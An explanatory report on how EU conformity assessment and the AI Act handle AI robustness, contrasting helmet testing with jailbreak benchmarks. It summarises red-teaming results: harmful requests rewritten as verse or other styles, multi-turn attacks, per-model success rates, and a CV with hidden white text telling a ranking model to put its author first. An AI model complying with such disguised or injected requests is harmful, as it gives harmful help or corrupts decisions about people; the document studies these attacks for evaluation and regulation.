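# Conformity Assessment of AI Robustness When Attacks Differ from the Test

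## How EU product law turns a test result into permission to sell

Conformity assessment is the procedure a maker uses, alone or with an outside body, to show that a product meets the legal requirements. The European Union requires it before toys, lifts, radios, medical devices and many other goods can be sold, and the AI Act of 2024 extends the requirement to some artificial intelligence systems. Much of the evidence comes from tests. A laboratory drops, heats or overloads a few samples, and the maker may sell a million copies based on the results.

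AI models fit this arrangement badly in one respect, because a model that refuses every harmful request in a fixed set of test questions may answer the same requests once somebody rewords them. Even an accurate test result may therefore give a buyer little information about how well the model resists people who are trying to break it. Regulators of older products have met versions of this problem under a common set of rules that dates from 2008. Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the EU adopted two acts on the same day that year. One supplies template provisions that legislators copy into the law for each type of product, so that the rules for toys and the rules for lifts share a structure. The other governs accreditation, the public control of the bodies that assess products.

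### From a legal requirement to a CE marking

A bicycle helmet, for example, counts as personal protective equipment, which falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/425* (2016). Annex II of the regulation contains the essential requirements, which are legal requirements that state a result to be achieved but not the technical method. The most important one for a helmet is, in substance, that it absorb enough shock to prevent injury. The requirement doesn't specify a drop height or any other number. Once legislators have agreed on the result, engineers can improve the method without a change to the law.

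The method comes from a harmonised standard. One of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes such a standard at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For helmets this is CEN's *EN 1078:2012+A1:2012* (2012), which also covers skateboarders and roller skaters. iTeh Standards' *Helmets for cyclists* summarises a draft revision that requires peak acceleration to stay below 250 g (250 times the acceleration of gravity) when the helmet strikes a flat anvil and a kerbstone-shaped anvil at set speeds. Unlike "enough", this is a requirement a laboratory can check, and doing so takes an afternoon.

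A standard has no special legal standing until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026) describes this process for standards on digital product passports, which are electronic identity records for goods. The Commission sent its request to the three organisations in July 2024 and changed the deadlines in November 2025. The organisations drafted six standards. The Commission then assessed the drafts against its request "together with" the organisations that had written them, and concluded that they satisfied the legal requirements. It published the references on 15 July 2026, and they took legal effect that day.

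Two years is quick for a standard, since the average is six. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission hopes to cut the average to four with a new Standardisation Regulation, proposed in October 2026. Even four years is a long time for any test that names particular attacks on software. The proposal would also let makers rely on interim documents while the full standard is being prepared. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the problems that led to the proposal. In some areas the Commission can write "common specifications" itself when the standards organisations fail to deliver. Ashton notes that, under a political deal of June 2026, it may do so without first requesting a standard from those organisations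 only as a last resort.

Once the citation is in the Official Journal, a helmet that meets the standard gains the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Harmonised standards are voluntary, as EU Transition Pathways' *EU personal protective equipment PPE regulation overview* confirms. If the standard does not suit an unusual design, such as an airbag that inflates around the cyclist's neck, the company can use other evidence to prove that the product meets the essential requirements. It then has to make the whole argument on its own, which is a strong reason to follow a standard where one fits.

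The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard deals with. If a law contains ten essential requirements and the standard deals with seven, the maker still has to prove that the product meets the other three. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body that looks after workplace safety in standardisation, warns users not to infer from a citation that a standard covers every necessary aspect, and advises them to look at all the available information on how complete it is. The Commission can also attach its own limits to a citation, as it did for radio equipment.

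The presumption of conformity can be rebutted. The European Commission describes its effect as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. An authority may buy a helmet in a shop, test it and show that it fails to protect the head, whatever the maker's file contains. A maker who has reason to believe that a product already on sale does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it.

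In practice, authorities rarely check products. Ashton reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and cites a Commission report that calls this surveillance "insufficient". Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels had grown so fast. In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four online marketplaces, and laboratory tests found 84% of products dangerous. Officials had chosen this category because they expected problems, so the figure does not describe goods in general. It does suggest that a right to rebut is only as useful as the checking behind it, and that problems missed by the test before sale may go undetected for a long time.

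As the last step before sale, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it assumes responsibility for the product's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the helmet. It keeps the technical file for ten years. The CE marking is the maker's own statement that the product meets the requirements, not an authority's seal of approval. Whether an outsider has examined the product first depends on the assessment route.

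### Who does the checking

The 2008 framework sets out assessment routes, called modules, from which legislators choose for each type of product. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by CEN and CENELEC, lists sixteen modules, from A to H1, most of which are variations on a few ideas.

The lightest procedure is internal control (module A), in which the manufacturer alone assesses the product. For protective equipment, it applies to category I, which covers minimal risks such as those gardening gloves guard against.

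Cycling helmets belong in category II, because a crash is well beyond a minimal risk but is not on the European Union's list for category III, the gravest risks, which includes drowning, falls from a height and bullet wounds. For category II, the maker must take the design to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body examines the technical design, a specimen, or both, and issues a certificate if the design meets the requirements (module B, "EU type-examination"). The maker then checks that each helmet leaving the factory matches the approved type (module C). Category III adds continuing outside control, through either random checks on finished products or an assessment of the maker's production quality system. A notified body's number appears next to the CE marking only in category III.

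The third idea is to assess the organisation that makes the product. Under full quality assurance (module H), the maker runs a system of procedures for design, production and testing, and the notified body assesses that system. Module H1 adds an examination of the design. According to the technical report, notified bodies working under the older medical device directives expected makers of software devices to use full quality assurance even if they also chose another route. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so product checks give too little assurance, and the assessor has to look at how the maker develops the software and monitors it after sale. The law no longer requires this, but iTeh Standards knows of no maker of a software device that has chosen type examination or product verification instead.

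One worry with helmets is that later copies may differ from the one tested in the laboratory, for example in their foam. Copies of a program are identical, so a test on one holds for all of them, but the inputs vary. Helmets take blows of various speeds and directions, while a language model can receive any text a person is able to type, and a test can cover only a tiny fraction of that. A sound development process makes bad surprises less likely, but it does not show a buyer how a particular model will respond to a particular trick. The AI Act has the same limitation because it draws on both internal control and the quality-system route.

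### When use differs from the test

The classic test for cycle helmets drops a helmeted headform straight down onto an anvil. A real cyclist is usually moving forward and hits the road at an angle, which twists the head as well as stopping it. Engineers would call this a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. CEN's *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), a draft of the revised standard, adds requirements on rotation after a new analysis of how cyclists hit their heads. According to iTeh Standards' summary, angular velocity must stay below 35 radians per second (between five and six turns a second) in an oblique impact at 6.5 metres per second. DIN's *Helmets for cyclists* (2025) lists a final draft of the revision dated March 2025. The existing standard had been in the Official Journal since December 2012, so for more than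 twelve years a maker could follow it without testing an oblique impact.

Most shift is of this ordinary kind. A camera system trained to detect pedestrians in Spanish sunshine is used in Finnish snow. A hospital replaces a scanner, and the new images are slightly sharper than those its diagnostic program was trained on. A chatbot tested on careful English gets questions from teenagers, or from people writing in their third language. These differences can cause serious harm, but nobody designs them to. Snow falls about as often whether or not the camera works in it, so a tester can record how common each condition is and add the missing ones to the next version of the test.

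A bicycle lock is different because thieves look for attacks that the test left out. Suppose a laboratory attacks a lock with bolt cutters and a hacksaw, and the lock holds. Thieves find out what the lock withstands and bring an angle grinder. The better known the test is, the easier their search becomes. Adding an angle grinder to the test helps until thieves find another method that works.

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same general way, so bolt cutters and angle grinders are separate families. For a language model, one family might be rewriting a harmful request as a poem, and another might be spreading it over several innocent-looking messages. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the system is meant to prevent. The rate depends on both the system and the attack distribution, meaning which families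 the attempts came from and in what proportions.

In an invented example, testers send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, 900 in plain wording and 100 as poems. It complies with 1% of the plain requests and 40% of the poems, so 49 attacks succeed, a rate of 4.9%. After release, attackers discover that poems work and send only poems. Their success rate is 40%, although the model hasn't changed. If the testers had left out the poems, they would have reported a rate of 1% for the same model.

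Any overall success rate is an average of the rates for each attack family, weighted by that family's share of the attempts. A tester can estimate the weights when they depend on the weather, the hardware or users' habits, but attackers shift them towards whichever family works best. A family that the test omits has a weight of zero, so the result gives no direct information about it, however many attempts the testers made with the others.

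The statement "this model is robust" has no definite meaning on its own. A robustness claim can be checked only if it specifies the system, the behaviour the system keeps, the conditions, and the limit. For example, a claim might be that version 3 of a chatbot, with its input filter switched on, refuses requests for instructions to make explosives when an attacker may reword a single English message up to 50 times, and that fewer than 1% of such attackers succeed. That claim no longer applies if the filter changes or the attacker is allowed a conversation of twenty messages.

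Laboratory results on helmets are similarly narrow. They establish that a particular model stayed below 250 g on specified anvils at specified speeds. The law requires more broadly that the helmet protect its wearer when properly maintained and used for its intended purpose. The presumption of conformity lets the maker rely on the test result to meet that requirement, because standards writers and the Commission have judged, once for the whole class of products, that passing the test is a good enough sign of protection in use. For helmets, that judgement was roughly sound but needed correction. Where attackers choose the conditions of use, such a judgement can become outdated as soon as they read the standard.

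Any regulated product therefore raises two questions: what a passed test entitles the maker to claim, and what happens when the conditions of use differ from the test. Regulators of radio equipment, breast implants, diesel cars, sterile medical devices, smart cards and fingerprint readers have all had to answer them, though for the implants and the diesel cars they did so only after a scandal.

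## Why a fixed benchmark can overstate a model's resistance to attack

A safety benchmark is the closest equivalent, for a language model, to dropping a helmet on an anvil. It consists of a fixed set of prompts, the model's answers, a judge that decides whether each answer is acceptable, and a score. The prompts ask for things the model should refuse, such as help with a violent crime. The score is usually the share of answers the judge marks unsafe, or a grade based on that share.

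A prominent example is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes tests for AI systems. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports. The prompts cover twelve categories of hazard, and MLCommons keeps some private so that developers can't train on the exact questions. MLCommons uses such prompts to represent a naive user, someone who isn't trying to get round a refusal.

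A fixed benchmark's score measures only how a model responds when people ask in roughly the way the benchmark asks, even if the questions are kept secret. This is still worth measuring, because a chatbot that will help anyone plan a burglary if they ask is a bad product, whatever more skilled attackers can do with it.

### The same requests in verse

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. A single-turn jailbreak is a single message meant to get past a model's refusals. The researchers gave 1,200 MLCommons prompts to 25 models from nine companies, once in the original prose and once in verse, and collected about 60,000 answers. Three judge models labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it that way. People settled the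 unclear cases.

The attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse. Another twenty poems that the researchers wrote themselves succeeded 62% of the time. Those poems cover a narrower set of subjects, so the difference between 43% and 62% doesn't show how much human writing raises the success rate.

The study's best-known figure, up to 18 times the prose baseline, roughly fits a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Across all 25 models the increase was a little over fivefold. The results for individual models are more interesting than either number. These are six of them, from Bisconti and colleagues:

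| Model | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.27% | 0.60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 2.01% | 5.45% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.10% | 6.14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 16.04% | 34.40% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 2.93% | 55.44% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 8.81% | 76.71% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Max are less than one percentage point apart in prose but 50 points apart in verse. A buyer who saw only the prose results would put them in the same class. That buyer would also choose Qwen3-Max over Grok 4, even though Qwen3-Max did much worse against verse. Because the prose test overstates resistance by different amounts for different models, a stricter pass mark on it could still let the wrong models through.

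"Universal" is too strong a word for these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks better in verse than in prose, and the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano rose only from 0.82% to 1.47%. Both are small models, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a model certified as safe may become less safe when its maker improves its ability to understand such requests.

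Most of the models in the table, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, have since been replaced by newer ones. So has Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which was also in the study. Buyers therefore can't rely on these figures to choose a model today. The figures are still good evidence about the benchmark, because the same 1,200 requests produced such different results when worded in two ways.

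Styles other than verse also work. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on 7,047 items, using five other literary and scholarly styles. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the restyled ones between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate of any company's, but it was still 16.73%. The rate for OpenAI's models was about 42%, compared with an average of 8.71% for verse in the poetry study. The two studies used different models, so style may not account for all of that difference. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a model that resists poems will resist restyled requests in general.

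Both studies come from Icaro Lab in Rome and start from MLCommons prompts, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The lab has also tried to find out why the attacks work. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of prose prompts and 46.92% of poems. They recorded its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next word the model writes, and trained simple classifiers on them.

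A classifier could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy from attention alone. Classifiers predicting whether the model's answer would be unsafe were right only about 66% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the poetic format, but largely separately from its detection of harmful content.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The classifiers predicted whether an answer would be unsafe, which is not quite the same as whether the model had detected the harm. The researchers acknowledge that the relevant signal may lie in parts of the model other than attention, and they studied only one model of moderate size. If they are right, making a model better at detecting poems won't fix the problem, because it already detects them. A model that refused all poetry would pass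 the test, but it couldn't help people with harmless poems.

### Whether the judges are right

All of these rates depend on automated judges, which there is good reason to distrust. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit based on 6,642 human-labelled answers. Four judges from the research literature agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than a coin toss would have. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful was the least successful after correction for false alarms. It generates up to 10,000 variants per request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

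The audit casts less doubt on the poetry results than it first appears to. It sampled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of them. This filtering had removed most easy cases, such as plain refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to hard cases, whereas a normal benchmark run also contains many easy ones. The audit also covered attacks other than poetry, on four fairly small open models. Bisconti and colleagues sent each prompt only once, so false alarms could not accumulate over repeated attempts.

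Their study has a different weakness. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. People checked 600 answers, about 1% of the total, and the researchers report that these checks agreed strongly with the judges' marks.

Judge error almost certainly does not explain the whole gap between prose and verse. The same judges marked both sets of answers, so their false alarm rate would have to be about 35 percentage points higher on verse. Some difference is likely, because odd prompts tend to get odd answers. But in the Qwen3-14B experiment, people checked all the answers, and the gap was 36 points. The exact size of the effect is less certain than reporting it to two decimal places suggests.

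It is harder to tell how harmful the answers were. The judges in the poetry study counted an answer as unsafe if it contained instructions or useful advice, but also if it merely showed "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", so a model that agreed to help and then wrote nonsense would fail. Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably a lower bound on the vulnerability. That is hard to accept if "vulnerability" means giving real help to criminals, because some of the 43% of answers counted as unsafe may have been useless to anyone.

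In version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons has started having judges give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it would help someone carry out the act. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. When nine people scored the same 40 answers, their agreement on the final verdict was high, at 0.88 (1 would be perfect), but their agreement on the two separate scores was only 0.54 and 0.63. People can evidently agree that an answer is unsafe without agreeing on whether it would help anyone. The wording of a robustness claim matters because the same answers will produce different rates for "refuses harmful requests" and "gives no useful help with them".

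### From test rates to the rate in use

A short formula gives the weighted average for any number of attack families. With w for a family's share of the attempts and r for its success rate, the rate in use, R, is the sum over all n families of share times success rate:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The shares add up to 1. Suppose there are two families, with plain requests succeeding 3% of the time and restyled ones 43%. A benchmark with no restyled prompts would measure a 3% success rate. If a tenth of the requests in use are restyled, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 43%, which is 7%. An attacker who always restyles succeeds 43% of the time.

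This calculation depends on having measured the 43% success rate for restyled requests. Without that measurement, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If a tenth of requests are restyled, the overall success rate in use then lies between 2.7% and 12.7%, which might be tolerable for some products. For an attacker who restyles every request, the range is still 0 to 100%.

The formula also treats each family's success rate as a single number, but attackers can usually change an attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 variants of one attack on 100 harmful requests. Against the open model Mistral-7B, an attacker who picks a variant at random would succeed on 16% of the requests on average, one who knows the best variant would succeed on 81%, and one who tries every variant would succeed on all of them. For Llama-3.1-8B,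 a more resistant model, the corresponding rates were 2.7%, 17% and 43%.

The paper recommends that testers publish both the average result over a stated mix of variants and the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds. The average should be used in the weighted sum, but the share is closer to the buyer's risk if the product lets people try again after a refusal, as nearly all chatbots do.

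Attackers can also hold a conversation instead of sending a single message. Cisco, which sells security products, compares the two methods on 15 models in its report *proprietary problems*. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell by almost 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. A tester therefore can't estimate one rate from the other by adding a fixed amount.

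### Results with and without attacks

MLCommons now tests the same models on plain prompts and on those prompts with known jailbreaks applied, then reports the difference. In October 2025, its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of them received a lower grade. This is useful support for the Icaro Lab results because it comes from a different organisation using different attacks.

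Version 1.0 followed in October 2026 and covered eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Maple and colleagues used 264 harmful requests and report results for eleven attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, but three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

The benchmark's designers warn against concluding that models have become much more robust in a year, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judges between the two versions. They also can't yet say why three models improved under attack. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may have misread some of the answers.

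A benchmark without attacks can mislead most on the subjects where models look safest. Without attacks, the models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. With attacks, the rates were 16.67% and 17.67%, so the difference between the two subjects almost disappeared. The rate for violent crime changed most, so a maker that advertises its very low rate without attacks can overstate its model's resistance to them. Models often look safest on the subjects where they have been trained hardest to refuse, and there an attack has the most refusals to get round.

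The overall 18.65% also averages over attacks of very different strength. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while several categories that mostly change the surface form of the request succeeded 12% to 15% of the time.

The judge's errors are another problem. On 859 answers labelled by people, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, a model that gave only safe answers would still have 37.9% of them flagged, twice the rate the benchmark found under attack. Presumably the labelled set contained more borderline answers than the full run. A tester would need the judge's error rates on the full run to correct the score, and those are unknown.

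None of the eight models is a leading commercial system. The best recent evidence on such systems comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Its testers used several hundred thousand prompts to search for "universal" jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. They then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one.

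They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. At least three of these four models already have successors, so these results are also becoming outdated.

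The results for the two stronger models show that language models need not fail as they did in the poetry study. A developer can build safeguards that hold against a wide range of known attacks. However, FAR.AI cautions that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". Its prices assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

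### Whether training on one style protects against others

Once a style of attack is public, developers can train their models to resist it. A developer whose model failed a test that used poems could add poems to the training data, retake the test and pass. The model may have learned to recognize a harmful request however it is worded, or only to refuse this kind of poem. If it learned only to refuse the poems, the pass overstates its resistance to other attacks.

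The evidence is mixed. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) trained a model called Laya on one family of attacks at a time, and the protection spread mostly to similar attacks. Training on one family that inserted a misleading sentence into the text protected almost as well against other families that did the same. Training on garbled characters helped little even against garbled characters, cutting those attacks' success rate by 5.8 points.

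*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after safety training on some categories of unfinished prompt, a model became more vulnerable to most of the categories left out. A maker that patched a model this way and retested only the patched categories would report an improvement, even though the model had become easier to attack in other ways.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes training a model to draft an answer and then check it for harm before replying. Adding more types of jailbreak to the training data improved the model's resistance to two types that the data didn't include. Variety seems to help, which fits the idea that a model trained on only one type of jailbreak will learn to recognize that type's disguise rather than the harmful request behind it.

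The most direct remedy is to train for consistency, so that a model refuses a disguised request just as it would refuse the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests and testing on 100 new requests. The test requests have the same format as the training ones, so the test can show that the model handles new requests in a familiar disguise, but not how it handles an unfamiliar one. Testing that requires someone to withhold at least one style of attack from the developers until training is over.

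## What the AI Act requires on robustness and who checks it

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to withhold attacks from developers. Its rule on robustness, Article 15, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, grading students, scoring borrowers or recognising faces. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, which come under the product laws listed in Annex I. An ordinary chatbot belongs to neither group. The Act has separate rules for the model behind it, and they don't lead to a certificate.

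### Errors, faults and attackers

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" or specify how to measure it. The second paragraph of *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, with help from organisations that specialise in measurement.

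The Act's next paragraph, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, and suggests backup systems as one remedy. The paragraph after that, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names several kinds of attack, including poisoning training data and designing inputs to make a model err.

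Which paragraph covers a reworded request depends on who sends it and why. Suppose a company uses a language model to rank CVs. If one applicant writes her CV as a long personal story and the model ranks her too low because it has seen few like it, that is a robustness failure. If another hides a line of white text telling the model to put him first, that is an attack. A third has read that the model favours a certain style and rewrites his CV to match, as a careers adviser might recommend. His CV could match, word for word, one by somebody who simply writes that way, so a tester who has only the text can't tell an attack from an accident.

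Most jailbreaks fit naturally under Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, which covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's output. Somebody who puts a request for explosives into verse is plainly trying to alter the output, but a paying customer is authorised to use the system. The sensible reading is that this authorisation doesn't extend to jailbreaking, though no court has ruled on the point and Article 15 doesn't apply yet.

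A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, according to the free sample on the iTeh Standards website. Rewriting a sentence as a sonnet is too large a change to fit that definition. It fits better under another of the draft's terms, "direct prompt injection", which means giving a system crafted instructions to make it behave contrary to its intended use. The draft therefore probably covers jailbreaks, but a maker that tested only swapped letters and odd punctuation could truthfully report that it had tested adversarial examples.

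*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It finds that Article 15 is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation, but that the article's list of vulnerabilities is poorly suited to agents. Article 9 fills part of this gap by requiring makers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. After the results on verse and other styles, it would be hard to argue that rewording is unforeseeable. Makers must also tell the organisations that deploy their systems what levels of robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and what foreseeable conditions could affect those levels.

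The choice of paragraph matters because different evidence counts for each. A maker can meet the cybersecurity requirements partly through an EU cybersecurity certificate or compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, but neither helps meet the robustness requirements. There is also a risk that the people writing the robustness and cybersecurity standards each leave rewording to the other standard.

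The Act's clearest rule on circumventing safeguards comes from a ban that is separate from its robustness requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". According to an explanatory recital, safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Makers must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

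This comes close to a robustness claim because it specifies the behaviour to prevent and roughly describes the attacker, who may reword a prompt but not rebuild the model. But it sets no maximum failure rate, so "reliably prevent" could mean one failure in a hundred or one in a million. Nobody has to certify the safeguards before sale, so they are tested when an authority investigates.

### Robustness of what, and to what

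*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises Article 15 for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds. A standard can supply these, as it does for the equally vague rule that a helmet must absorb enough shock, so this criticism is weak on its own. The paper's more serious point is that no single number could make the rule work for AI, because robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. A tester has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what").

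They illustrate this with two image classifiers that look for disease. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tried it on American ones. Both teams compared the same measure of accuracy before and after these changes to the images. Still, resistance to deliberate attacks is not evidence that a classifier will work on images from a new hospital, or vice versa. For text, Tamponi and colleagues list changes of style, typing errors and word substitutions as things to test.

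Refusing harmful requests counts towards robustness only if someone has included it in the behaviour the system must maintain. Tamponi and colleagues take performance to mean how well a system does its intended task. By that definition, a CV-ranking system's performance hasn't dropped if it drafts a threatening letter in response to a poem but still ranks applicants as well as before.

Tamponi and colleagues are also sceptical of "horizontal" standards, which apply to AI systems of every kind. The Commission's research service wants a small number of them that are still prescriptive enough to guide particular uses, a combination Tamponi and colleagues call hardly feasible. They propose general standards with specific ones for each field beneath them. A public repository would hold recommended tests, and makers could suggest additions.

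This would work well for ordinary distribution shift, such as differences between hospital scanners. It is less convincing for attacks, because the proposal relies on an "exhaustive" catalogue of input changes for each field, and Tamponi and colleagues concede that identifying every risk is unrealistic. Their repository could grow faster than a standard, but new entries would only be advice. A maker could pass the old test in the cited standard and keep the presumption of conformity while ignoring a new test in the repository.

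### Who is assessed before sale

For most systems in Annex III, nobody outside the company checks the system before sale. Under internal control, the maker, which the Act calls the provider, verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical file against the requirements and signs the declaration. A firm that sells credit-scoring software therefore decides what "appropriate" robustness means, chooses the tests and judges the results.

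Biometric systems are the exception. Annex III covers remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, as well as emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive characteristics, but not systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be. Makers of the listed systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, as they do for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction, which it has done with standards for radio equipment.

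Under this rule, makers of these biometric systems must submit to an outside assessment while no harmonised standard on robustness exists. Once the Commission has cited a full set of standards, they no longer need that assessment. If the robustness tests in those standards turn out to be weak, the outside assessors, who are best placed to notice, may no longer be checking the systems.

Under Annex VII, notified bodies examine the quality management system and the technical file, and can demand more evidence. A notified body that isn't satisfied with the maker's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. If all other means fail, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters. An assessor who distrusts a benchmark score can therefore attack the system with methods the maker has never seen, but doesn't have to do anything more if the score seems satisfactory. The Act doesn't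 define "adequate", just as it doesn't define "appropriate".

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure, which also covers Article 15 and the Act's other technical requirements. The notified body has the same powers to test and to see the model as under the Act's own procedure. Some product laws let makers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, they can do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 keeps that condition, but removes machinery from this arrangement and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law.

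| System | Check before sale | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education or credit system (Annex III) | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric system (Annex III) | Internal control if the maker fully applied the standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a medical device, lift or similar product (Annex I) | The product's own procedure | 2 August 2028 |
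| Safety component in machinery | The machinery law's procedure | Equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose chat model | None | Does not apply |

It is unclear whether there will be enough competent assessors, since someone qualified to inspect lifts, for example, may not know how to attack a neural network. The amended Act lets notified bodies for Annex I products assess AI for now, if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each designation will use codes to specify which technologies a body can assess. Generative AI has its own code, and agents fall under a code for emerging technologies.

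### Chat models have duties but no certificate

The models in the poetry study are general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires their makers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give those companies the information they need. It sets no minimum level of robustness.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. The EU doesn't certify these models, but the duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 will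 apply to any of the systems it does certify.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter concentrates on four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, serious cyberattacks, and large-scale harmful manipulation. Companies that sign commit to safeguards that stay sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must evaluate how well the safeguards work and how people might get round them. Evaluators must try about as hard to draw dangerous abilities out of the model as realistic misusers would.

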